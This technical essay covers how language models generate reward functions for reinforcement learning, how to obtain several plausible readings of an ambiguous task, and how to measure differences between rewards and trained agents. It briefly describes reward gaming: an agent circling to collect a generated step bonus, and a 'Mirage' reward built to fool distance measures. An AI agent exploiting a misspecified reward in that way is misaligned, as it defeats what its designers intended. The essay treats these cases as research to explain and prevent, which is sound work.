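*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later systems follow. It gives the language model GPT-4 the task statement and the source code of a simulated environment, without any existing reward code. The model needs the source code because a reward function can use only quantities that the environment records. For the parcel robot, these might be minutes elapsed, parcels delivered and parcels damaged. If the environment doesn't record noise, no candidate can have a term for it. The model returns a short Python program that computes the reward at each step and lists its components separately.

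Eureka samples 16 programs at a time, partly because some crash. It trains an agent on each working program and scores it with a fitness function, a measure of success that comes with the task. The model then receives the best program and a summary of how each component changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment. The winning reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated robot tasks.

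*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes, instead of the source code. It also ran each program and returned any error messages to the model, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained on expert reward functions.

Xie and colleagues also ran into ambiguous task statements. They told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, which leaves open whether its belly should face up or down. A robot told to open a cabinet could pull the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge is more likely to cause damage. Their system picks one reading, trains an agent, shows the user a video and rewrites the reward function based on the user's comments. This works when the video shows the problem, but a video from the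 parcel robot's training building would not show it.

### Searching for the best reward function

Eureka runs five searches per environment, each with five rounds of 16 programs, so it generates 400 reward functions and keeps one. If the task statement has several readings, the fitness function determines which one Eureka keeps, and Eureka discards the rest.

Ma and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they taught a simulated humanoid to run. They replaced the automatic summaries with a person's written comments, then asked 20 people to compare the resulting agent with one trained on Eureka's highest-scoring reward function. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower.

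Newer systems search better but still look for a single best reward function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* replaces the human-made fitness function with measures of success that a language model derives from the task description. This saves work, but the rewards and the measures used to judge them now both depend on how language models interpret the same description, so both may reflect the same questionable interpretation. The average candidate failed in these experiments, so the system needs many runs to find a good one.

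In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that the variety in Eureka's samples comes mainly from chance. Their system uses three kinds of prompt: an "Explorer" that asks for reward terms unlike those in the best functions so far, a "Guardian" that asks for cautious repairs, and an "Evolver" that asks for combinations of good functions. The Explorer supplies 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth, so the system no longer pushes for variety by the end. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise the search as a tree and include a prompt that asks for a reward function structurally different from others in the tree. Both systems output the reward function with the highest score.

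Unusual candidates can score low. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, Chang and colleagues report a mean score of 4.9 for the Explorer's reward functions and 18.8 for the Guardian's. Some low scorers are bad at training an agent, but others could express a reading of the task that the fitness function doesn't measure. Those belong in the plausible set, but the score alone can't distinguish them from the bad ones.

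Dropping candidates early is also risky. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat generated rewards as hypotheses and compare them at several points during training. They found the rankings unreliable while the agent was still weak. On a drawer-opening task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward function that gave frequent hints of progress, but later comparisons favoured a different one.

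### Ways to widen the pool

The easiest method is to ask the same model the same question many times. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats each answer as a random draw from the reward functions that the model might write for that environment. In refinement, each new version depends on the previous one and its training record. This helps repair a reward function that trains badly, but it also makes the candidates more like those that have already worked. To cover the whole range, it is therefore better to take fresh samples first, then repair each one without changing the interpretation of the task it is based on.

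Rewording the task statement may bring out readings that the original wording rarely produces. Wu and colleagues did something close to this when they built pools of candidates from several prompt variants and settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. But a paraphrase can change the task, so the admission test should always use the original wording. For example, "as fast as you safely can" puts safety first, unlike "quickly and without damage".

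Chang and colleagues compared three recent language models and found that they approach reward design differently, so using several can make the candidates less alike. Alternating between models didn't beat the best single model, but that matters only if the goal is the highest score.

Having people write the candidates is the most expensive option and probably the most informative, since a pharmacist and a bookseller know different things about broken parcels. But people aren't reliable at programming rewards. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said the rewards they had designed were suboptimal. When they started Eureka from human-written reward functions, it improved on them in every task they tried. They guess that people know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into rewards. If so, people should describe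 each reading of the task in words, and a language model should write the code for it.

A designer can also ask for variety directly, by having the model list different readings of the task before it writes any code, or by using prompts like the Explorer's. Pushing too hard for variety produces reward functions that nobody intended, such as a bonus for taking the stairs, so the admission test has to reject more candidates. It can also produce ten reward functions with different structures that all express the same reading.

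### Different wording, the same logic

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, examined samples from a single Eureka round and found that some differed in little except their variable names. For a four-legged robot that had to run forward, two of the 16 samples rewarded forward speed with a weight of 1 and penalised large movements with a weight of 0.01. They named the speed term differently ("forward_velocity_reward" and "velocity_reward"), and both scored 2.012. Yang and colleagues conclude that Eureka's samples may differ mostly in wording. A round of 16 programs can therefore contain far fewer than 16 distinct ideas, though the paper shows only a few examples, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

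To find duplicates before spending time on training, they give each reward component $r$ an uncertainty score:

$$U(r) = 1 - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} u\big(\max(S_{\text{text}}, S_{\text{semantic}}) - \omega\big)$$

$K$ is the number of samples, here 16. $S_{\text{text}}$ measures how closely the component's text matches a component in sample $k$, and $S_{\text{semantic}}$ is how close they are in meaning, measured with a language model that turns text into vectors. The step function $u$ is 1 if the larger of these similarities exceeds the threshold $\omega$, set at 0.95, and 0 otherwise. So $U$ is the share of samples without a close match. A component that matches 12 of the 16 samples scores 0.25, and one that matches a single sample scores 0.94.

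Yang and colleagues also compare whole reward functions, group those with a similarity above 0.95, and train an agent on only one from each group. Components that scored above 0.9 were often ones that human designers had not used. Removing them from a reward function for a robot hand made training worse, so rare components can be valuable.

This filter suits their system, but it could discard reward functions that belong in a plausible set. For example, the parcel robot's reward could be `10 * parcels - minutes - 5 * damaged` or `10 * parcels - minutes - 20 * damaged`. The Python tool that Yang and colleagues use to compare text gives these programs a similarity of 0.96, so the filter would treat them as duplicates and discard one. Yet in the new building, a robot using the first breaks three parcels, while a robot using the second breaks none. Losing one does little harm in Yang and colleagues'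 system because a separate optimiser tunes the weights afterwards, but in the parcel task the person left the weight on damage open.

The system in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) identifies reward components with high uncertainty, uses a language model to generate alternatives and keeps the most consistent one. This removes unusual readings of the task along with the mistakes, so the method is poorly suited to producing multiple plausible reward functions.

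A better approach is to collect the different structures from language models and people, then vary the weights within each structure systematically. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, did the systematic part for agents that cook together in a simulation of the video game Overcooked. The game rewards delivered orders, and designers usually add small rewards for useful steps such as putting an ingredient in a pot. Powell and colleagues used six such rewards, each with a weight between 0 and 10, and compared four ways of choosing ten sets of weights:

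| Method | Average share of each weight's range covered |
|---|---|
| Divide each range into ten bands and draw once from each | 96.7% |
| Draw every weight at random | 91.7% |
| Ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sets that are diverse and perform well | 83.3% |
| Pick the best of 1,000 random sets, as predicted by a small neural network | 63.3% |

Powell and colleagues trained agents on each set of weights, let the resulting ten agents vote on every action, and paired this ensemble with partners trained on unknown weights. The bands and the neural network did best, earning 62% to 119% more from orders than an ensemble whose members had all trained on the same weights. Random weights earned only 27% to 51% more, which they attribute to the lack of any effort to ensure performance or diversity.

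The neural network did well with the narrowest coverage because it chose weights that looked likely to score highly. A designer with an ambiguous task can't choose reward functions this way, because there is no score for what the person meant. The Overcooked agents also all have the same goal, delivering orders, so their different weights don't represent different interpretations of a task.

The bands still apply, however. With $k$ between 0 and 20, ten bands always include at least two values of $k$ for which plan Q is best, while ten random draws miss plan Q's range about 4% of the time.

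### Training for disagreement

All of these methods generate the candidates first and check afterwards whether they disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes disagreement part of the training. It deals with classifiers rather than reward functions, but the problem has the same form. Suppose every cow in a set of labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds will both get every label right, but they will disagree about a cow in the desert. Ordinary training produces only one classifier, usually based on the easiest feature to learn, and networks trained separately tend to rely on that same feature.

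Lee and colleagues start from the set of all functions with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the labelled data, and link it to Rashomon sets. The set is far too large to explore, so they add unlabelled data from the conditions in which the classifier will be used. They treat two functions as the same if both give the same predictions on all the unlabelled data.

They then train one neural network with several output "heads", each of which is a separate classifier. Training minimises

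$$\sum_i E_i + a \sum_{i \ne j} I_{ij} + b \sum_i D_i$$

$E_i$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled data, and keeping it low makes every head accurate there. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the predictions of heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled data, or how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. $D_i$ measures how far head $i$'s mix of answers is from an expected mix, and keeping it low stops a head from labelling every new picture a cow. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the weights of the last two terms.

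Maximising disagreement would not make the heads use different features, because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same feature. In a set of 100 unlabelled pictures, with 25 for each combination of animal and background, the animal head and the background head agree on 50. Knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. If a second head contradicted the animal head on all 100 pictures, their mutual information would be one bit, the highest possible, because each answer would determine the other.

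To choose a head, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, ask for labels on the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. In the cow and camel problem, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose. One more label was also enough to find the better head in a similar test, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, and each digit always appeared with the same vehicle in the labelled data.

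Lee and colleagues also tested their method on more realistic data, including a bird data set in which every labelled waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. Their method reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Giving the ensemble the same selection step raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because both networks did poorly on that combination. Selection likewise can't make up for a set of candidate reward functions that are all poor.

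With four labels from the new conditions, the method beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128. It also scored 90.4% on tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, compared with 86.7% for the best rival. But it lost to a rival method on a data set of celebrity faces in which the misleading feature was only partly reliable. When the researchers tuned both methods on the worst group, it scored 55.0% on that group, compared with 81.1% for the rival.

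Lee and colleagues could check coverage completely in only one case, a simple two-dimensional problem, where 20 linear heads spanned the full range of linear classifiers that fit the labels.

For the parcel robot, the labelled data would be runs that the person has already judged, and the unlabelled data would be runs in new buildings. Training would then look for reward functions that agree on plans A and B but rank P, Q and S differently. This works only if parcels break in some of the unlabelled runs.

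The platform game CoinRun presents the same puzzle with rewards instead of labels. An agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" therefore explain the rewards equally well. When researchers move the coin, trained agents tend to ignore it and run to the end.

A research proposal in AI safety uses CoinRun as a first test for algorithms that extract several simple reward functions from the same data, including one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. Under the proposal, the extracted functions should also be independent of each other, and ideally every other possible reward function should be a function of them. The coin and the end of the level are obviously separate goals, but other tasks need a general definition of independence, which the proposal leaves as an open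 problem.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose a language model produces a particular reading with probability $p$ each time it writes a reward function. If the samples are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

| How often the model produces the reading | Missed by 16 samples | Missed by 60 | Missed by 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.03 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
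| 5% of the time | 0.44 | 0.05 | less than 0.001 |
| 1% of the time | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

A batch of 16 samples, the usual size in these systems, would miss a reading that appears in 5% of samples nearly half the time. For a reading that appears with probability $p$ in each sample, a 95% chance of finding it takes roughly $3/p$ samples. Finding all of several rare readings takes more. If three readings each appear in 5% of samples, a batch of 60 will miss at least one of them about 13% of the time.

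Only independent samples count here. A five-round search by Chang and colleagues produces 80 reward functions, but only the first 16 are independent, because later prompts include earlier winners. If the model never produces a particular reading, perhaps because it always misreads the statement in the same way, drawing more samples won't produce it either.

Extra candidate reward functions cost little to generate. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the language model cost less than one yuan per search on every task, while a whole search took between 46 minutes and about 12 hours on four graphics cards, mostly to train agents. A designer can therefore generate 300 candidates, group those that reflect the same reading of the task, and train agents on a few from each group.

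These counts describe the language model's output, not how likely the user is to want each reading. If 70 of 100 samples set $k$ near 10, 25 set it near 5 and 5 set it near 20, the 5% for $k = 20$ would change with another model, prompt or temperature. A pharmacist who asks for delivery "without damage" may be almost certain to want $k = 20$. The counts also depend on how many ways there are to write each reading as code.

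Agreement among a language model's samples is not good evidence that people would agree. Yang and colleagues treat consistent output as a sign that a model knows the task well, which may be reasonable when the goal is working code. But a model could write the same reward function 16 times even if people were evenly divided on what the task meant. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's reward functions correlated only weakly with those that human experts wrote for the same tasks. This evidence is imperfect, because Eureka had selected its functions for high scores and different numbers can express the same interpretation. Still, it doesn't support using a language model's samples to estimate how many people hold each interpretation.

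A designer should therefore apply the same admission test to a reading that appears once in 300 samples as to one that appears 200 times. Evidence about how likely each reading is has to come from the people who set such tasks.

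## Measuring whether different reward functions produce different behaviour

If a designer has 300 candidate reward functions, most of them will contain different numbers. Many of these differences can't affect what an agent does, and the designer can identify some of those algebraically before training anything. For the rest, the designer can compare the reward functions with each other, which takes little compute, or compare agents trained on them, which takes more compute but measures differences in behaviour more directly.

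### Differences that cannot change the best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number $\lambda$ does not change which policy is best. A return is a sum of rewards, so every expected return is also multiplied by $\lambda$, and the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative factor would reverse the ranking, and zero would make all policies equal.

Adding the same number to every step doesn't change which plan is best if all runs have the same length or go on forever. But a delivery run ends when the robot finishes, so slower plans collect more of the added points. Suppose a designer adds 2 points per minute to the reward function with $k = 10$ in the new building. Plan P now earns 140, plan Q earns 118 and plan S earns 85, so the best plan changes from Q to P, the slowest one.

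Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change that does leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to give an agent hints during training. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, and then adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

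To see why this is safe, add up the shaping terms over a run of $T$ steps with their discounts:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the run starts, which the policy doesn't control. The term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero in a run that never ends, and it is zero in a run that ends as long as final states have zero potential. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount.

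Suppose a path has two steps, from a start to a middle to an end, with a discount factor of 0.9. The potentials of the three states are 0, 5 and 0, and the rewards for the two steps are 0 and 10.

| Step | Reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Middle to end | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |

The discounted sum of the shaping terms is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the return is 9 with or without shaping. If the agent can also take a shortcut directly from the start to the end that earns 6, the shortcut's shaping term is zero, and the agent prefers the longer path by 9 to 6 in both cases.

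*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) includes the condition on final states in its definition of shaping. The condition is easy to break. If the final state has a potential of 40 instead of 0, the longer path earns 41.4 and the shortcut earns 42. The agent now takes the shortcut, because it collects the large final potential one step earlier.

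Bonuses written by a language model usually aren't potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a generated function that gave an agent 0.02 points for every forward step in a puzzle with a key and a locked door. The agent walked in circles to collect these points and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. With potential-based shaping, walking in a circle earns nothing extra, because the agent loses any bonus it gained by the time it returns to its starting point.

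However, two reward functions that are guaranteed to have the same best policy can still produce different agents in training. With shaping, the agent receives 4.5 points after one step, whereas without it the agent receives nothing until the end of the path, which it may never reach if it explores at random.

Two reward functions can also differ harmlessly in how they penalise broken parcels. Suppose that taking a corner fast breaks a parcel 10% of the time. One designer subtracts 20 points when a parcel breaks. Another subtracts 2 points for every fast corner, whether or not anything breaks. The average penalty for a fast corner is 2 points in both cases, so each policy has the same expected return under both reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call this change $S'$-redistribution because it moves reward among the possible next states $s'$ while keeping the average the same.

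Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if positive scaling, potential-based shaping and $S'$-redistribution can turn one into the other. Agreeing only on which policies are best is a weaker condition, so more pairs of reward functions meet it.

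### What the evidence cannot tell apart

The same algebra shows how much an analyst can learn about a reward function from a given kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions would fit the evidence equally well even if the supply were unlimited. If there is more than one, they call the true reward function "partially identifiable".

| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
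|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The policy of a demonstrator who makes Boltzmann errors | Shaping and $S'$-redistribution |
| Comparisons of whole runs by a judge who makes Boltzmann errors | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for steps that can never happen |
| The exact return of every possible run | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps that can never happen |

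"Boltzmann errors" are mistakes that become exponentially less likely the more reward they lose. A demonstrator who makes such mistakes reveals more about the reward function than one who never makes any. If one of two actions is worse by 1 point, a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ picks it 27% of the time, but if it is worse by 3 points, they pick it only 5% of the time. We can therefore infer how much worse the action is from how often they pick it. A perfect demonstrator never picks the worse action in either case, so their choices don't reveal the size of the difference.

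This advantage depends on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed way, which they don't. Skalse and Abate prove that inference that assumes a perfect demonstrator tolerates no deviation from that assumption. For recovering how the reward function ranks all policies, the Boltzmann version tolerates a wrong value of $\beta$ but no other error. An analyst with real demonstrations will probably learn less than the table suggests.

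Comparisons without errors reveal only how a person ranks the options, and a ranking may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance. With both $k = 9$ and $k = 10$, the parcel plans rank Q, then P, then S. Suppose the robot could also take a gamble that gives Q or S with equal probability. With $k = 9$ the gamble is worth 60.5 points, more than the 60 for P. With $k = 10$ it is worth only 58.5. An analyst who had a person's perfect ranking of the three plans therefore still wouldn't know whether the robot should gamble.

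Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the environment the evidence came from. For example, the analyst doesn't need to know the potentials, because they don't affect which policy is best. Combining two kinds of evidence also helps when each resolves ambiguity that the other leaves. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so evidence from several environments is more promising than another kind of evidence from the same one.

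The serious problem appears when the environment changes, such as when the parcel robot moves from the training building, where nothing breaks, to the new one.

Even a small change in the building can make the two designers' robots behave differently. Suppose a robot loses 3 points for time when it takes a corner slowly. In the old building, a fast corner loses 2 points on average under either reward function, so both robots corner fast. In a building with rougher floors, a fast corner breaks a parcel 30% of the time. Under the reward function that penalises breakages, a fast corner now loses 6 points on average, so that robot slows down. The other robot still loses 2 points and keeps cornering fast.

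Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a new environment changes the probabilities of some actions' outcomes, then for any choice of rewards for those actions, there is a reward function that gives them those rewards on average in the new environment. That function also fits the old environment exactly as well as the true one does.

Changing the discount factor without recomputing the shaping can also make the agent choose the wrong path. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no shaping, the two-step path is worth 5 points and the shortcut 6, so the agent should take the shortcut. But if the designer computed the shaping for a discount factor of 0.9, the longer path appears to be worth 7, and the agent takes that instead.

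These proofs show that a bad reward function exists, but a designer doesn't have to choose it. A person or language model writing code is unlikely to produce the strangest functions that the theorem allows. The proof about changed probabilities also fails if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on what happens afterwards. But a penalty for breakage does depend on what happens afterwards, and both designers in the example with the fast corners wrote sensible reward functions.

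### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Training an agent on every candidate takes hours, so it would be useful to measure how different two reward functions are without training. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work. If $R$ is a reward function, then $R$ and $1000R$ are numerically far apart but have the same best policy. $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are nearly identical, yet a robot trained on the first would protect the parcels and a robot trained on the second would smash them.

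The distance between two reward functions should therefore be zero if they differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour. A pseudometric allows this because it can be zero between two different functions, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives this as the reason to use one for rewards.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by removing the effect of shaping. For each step, it replaces the reward with

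$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[ \gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S') \big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the analyst chooses. The first term inside the brackets adds the average reward for leaving the state that the agent has just entered. The next subtracts the average reward for leaving the state it came from, and the last subtracts an overall average. If a designer raises the potential of $s'$, the step into $s'$ pays more, but leaving $s'$ pays less by an amount that cancels it.

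For example, on the path with the shortcut, we can give all three places equal weight and let impossible moves, such as going from the end back to the start, earn zero before shaping. The original rewards of 0, 10 and 6 (for the shortcut) then become −0.6, 5.07 and 2.4. The shaped rewards of 4.5, 5 and 6 become exactly the same three numbers.

EPIC then compares the two converted reward functions over a sample of steps, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. It computes their correlation $\rho$ and turns it into a distance:

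$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Positive scaling does not change correlation, so this step removes the effect of the remaining harmless difference that EPIC is designed to discount. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the return that an agent loses, by one reward function's measure, when it follows a policy that is best for another:

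$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16 K \lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma} D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

Here $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards, and $K$ measures how badly the sample of steps under-represents the steps that the two best policies take. The bound holds in untested environments, provided the sample covers the steps that occur there. But it is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward size of 1 and a perfect $K$ of 1, a distance of 0.01 only limits the loss to 16 points. If the analyst samples all steps evenly in an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, $K$ could be as high as 40,000.

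The EPIC distance can detect differences that a test run would miss. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for a small grid. If the agent always moves where it intends to, the same policy is best under both, so the two would look equivalent in a test run. But their EPIC distance is 0.27, and on a slippery grid the best policies differ, because under Cliff it is worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from a dangerous edge.

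The coverage condition matters in practice too. In a maze where the agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal, Gleave and colleagues wrote a reward function called Mirage, designed to fool such distances. It matches the true reward almost everywhere, but pays more than the real goal near one remote spot. They compared it with a reward function that a network had learned from examples of the true reward:

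| | Mirage | Learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth, steps sampled from random movement | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Distance from the truth, steps sampled from an expert | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Distance from the truth, steps sampled from a mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.026 |
| True return of an agent trained on it | −30.4 | −5.5 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. When the steps came only from random movement or only from the expert, Mirage looked like the better of the two reward functions, even though the agent trained on it performed terribly. Only the mixture included enough visits to the remote spot to show the problem.

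EPIC's sample can also be too broad. The conversion formula combines states independently, so it uses rewards for physically impossible moves. A hand-written function will return a number for these moves, but a learned one was not trained on anything like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that this lack of training leads to inaccurate reward values. Its alternative, DARD, uses information about which moves the environment allows.

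Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and defined a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance takes three steps. The analyst converts each reward function to a standard form that removes both shaping and $S'$-redistribution, divides the result by its size to remove scaling, and measures the ordinary distance between the two results. One way to do the conversion is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and compute

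$$c(R)(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[ R(s, a, S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') \big] - V^\pi(s)$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$. The result is how much better each action is than what $\pi$ would do on average.

On the path with the shortcut, let $\pi$ choose between the two routes by tossing a coin. The start is then worth 7.5 points, halfway between 9 and 6. The longer route gets a standard score of 1.5 and the shortcut gets −1.5, with or without shaping. If the shortcut earned 12 points instead of 6, the scores would be −1.5 and 1.5. After division by size, these are the exact opposites of the original scores, so the distance is 1, the maximum when the analyst halves the final result. If the shortcut earned 8 points, the scores would be 0.5 and −0.5. After division by size, these are identical to the original scores, so the distance is 0. With only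 one choice to make, the distance depends only on which route earns more points.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance $d$ limits regret from above. If $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big( \max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi) \big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

for a constant $U$ that depends on the environment. This measures the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, which is usually what the designer cares about. The EPIC bound uses the size of the rewards instead, and rewards can be large while the gap is tiny. STARC distances also limit regret from below, so a large distance means that some switch between policies that looks like an improvement under $R_2$ is a real loss under $R_1$. EPIC has no such lower limit.

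In tests on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Small technical choices can make a large difference, though: using other measures of size and distance in the EPIC version cut its correlation to 0.052. In a continuous task with a robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. The estimates did put four reward functions in the expected order, so in large environments the ranking is safer to trust than the numbers.

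STARC distances also depend on the environment. Skalse and Abate show that any change in the probabilities of what follows an action, however small, moves some pair of reward functions from being impossible to tell apart to being at the maximum distance of 1. A change in the discount factor has the same effect unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens.

### Why reward distance can mislead about behaviour

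Two agents can act differently even when the distance between their reward functions is small and a guarantee applies, because the guarantees only bound regret. For example, the best plan switches from S to Q at $k = 6.5$. Two values of $k$ just either side of 6.5 give very similar reward functions and a tiny regret, as the theorems imply, but the two robots follow different plans.

A large distance doesn't mean that the agents will act differently either, because the distances also depend on how a reward function ranks bad policies. With $k = 7$ the parcel plans rank Q, S, P, and with $k = 11$ they rank Q, P, S. The distance between the two reward functions is above zero, but both robots follow Q. Gleave and colleagues mention an extreme case, an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy earns the same expected return there, so optimising the wrong reward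 function doesn't lower the return.

It also isn't informative to find that two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that if an agent may choose its actions at random, this is true of any two reward functions unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

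Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A person values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward function leaves out the kitchen. If the robot always cleans the same rooms, the person and the reward function never rank two choices in opposite orders. They can do so if the robot acts partly at random. Suppose it cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The reward function scores this plan at 0.9 points on average, below the 1 point for cleaning only the attic, while the person scores it at 1.8, above the attic's 1 point.

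So nearly every pair of candidates in a plausible set will rank some policies differently. The designer needs to know whether they differ on policies that training would produce, and has to look at what the trained agents do to find out. Reward distances are still useful for finding duplicates and for choosing which candidates to train agents on.

### Measuring what the agents do

The simplest measure of behavioural multiplicity adapts ambiguity, the measure that Marx and colleagues use for classifiers. Collect $n$ situations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, ask each trained policy what it would do in each of them, and count the share of situations in which at least one pair of policies acts differently:

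$$B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{l=1}^{n} \max_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big[ \pi_i(x_l) \ne \pi_j(x_l) \big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the policies differ and 0 if they don't. If the policies are stochastic, the designer can replace it with the difference between their action probabilities. Unlike ambiguity, $B$ doesn't require a baseline model. But like ambiguity, it can only rise as the designer adds agents, so the designer should report the number of agents with it.

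Suppose three parcel robots agree in 46 situations out of 50 and differ only at four sharp corners. Then $B$ is only 8%, but if parcels break only at sharp corners, those four situations account for all the damage. Conversely, $B$ can be high because of a difference nobody cares about, such as two robots going round every pillar on different sides.

The comparison also depends on which situations the designer tests. Unlike a classifier, a robot influences which situations it encounters. If it turns left at the first junction, it never sees the corridor on the right. If the designer takes situations from only one robot's runs, the other robots may face states they never met in training, where their choices are close to arbitrary. It is better to draw situations from every robot's runs and to report separately on those that several robots reach.

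A different measure compares where the agents spend their time. Skalse and colleagues define the visit count of a state and action as the expected number of times that a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

$$F^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}[s_t = s, a_t = a] \Big]$$

A policy's expected return is then each reward multiplied by its visit count, added up: $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a) F^\pi(s,a)$. The visit counts contain everything about the policy that any reward function of this kind can respond to. Multiplying them by $1 - \gamma$ makes them add up to 1, which gives a share of time $d^\pi(s,a)$ for each state and action. The distance between two policies is half the total difference between their shares:

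$$D(\pi, \pi') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s,a} \big| d^\pi(s,a) - d^{\pi'}(s,a) \big|$$

The distance between two agents is 0 when they spend the same share of their time on each action in each place, and 1 when they never do the same thing in the same place. If one robot spends all its time in the front corridor, another splits its time equally between the front and back corridors, and both act the same way in the front corridor, the distance is 0.5.

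This distance comes with a useful guarantee of its own. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in either direction, then

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le \frac{2 R_{\max}}{1 - \gamma} D(\pi, \pi')$$

for every such reward function, including ones that nobody has written. If one robot passes a room of sleeping patients and another doesn't, the visit distance shows the difference even though no candidate has a term for noise. A measure based on the candidates' own returns can't do that.

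The measure's main weakness is that it treats all differences as equally important. A robot that breaks a parcel once in a thousand steps may be only 0.001 away from one that never does, while a robot that keeps to the left side of every corridor may be nearly 1 away from one that keeps to the right. The designer can avoid this by comparing quantities people care about, such as broken parcels, minutes taken and time near patients, instead of raw states, but someone has to decide in advance what those quantities are.

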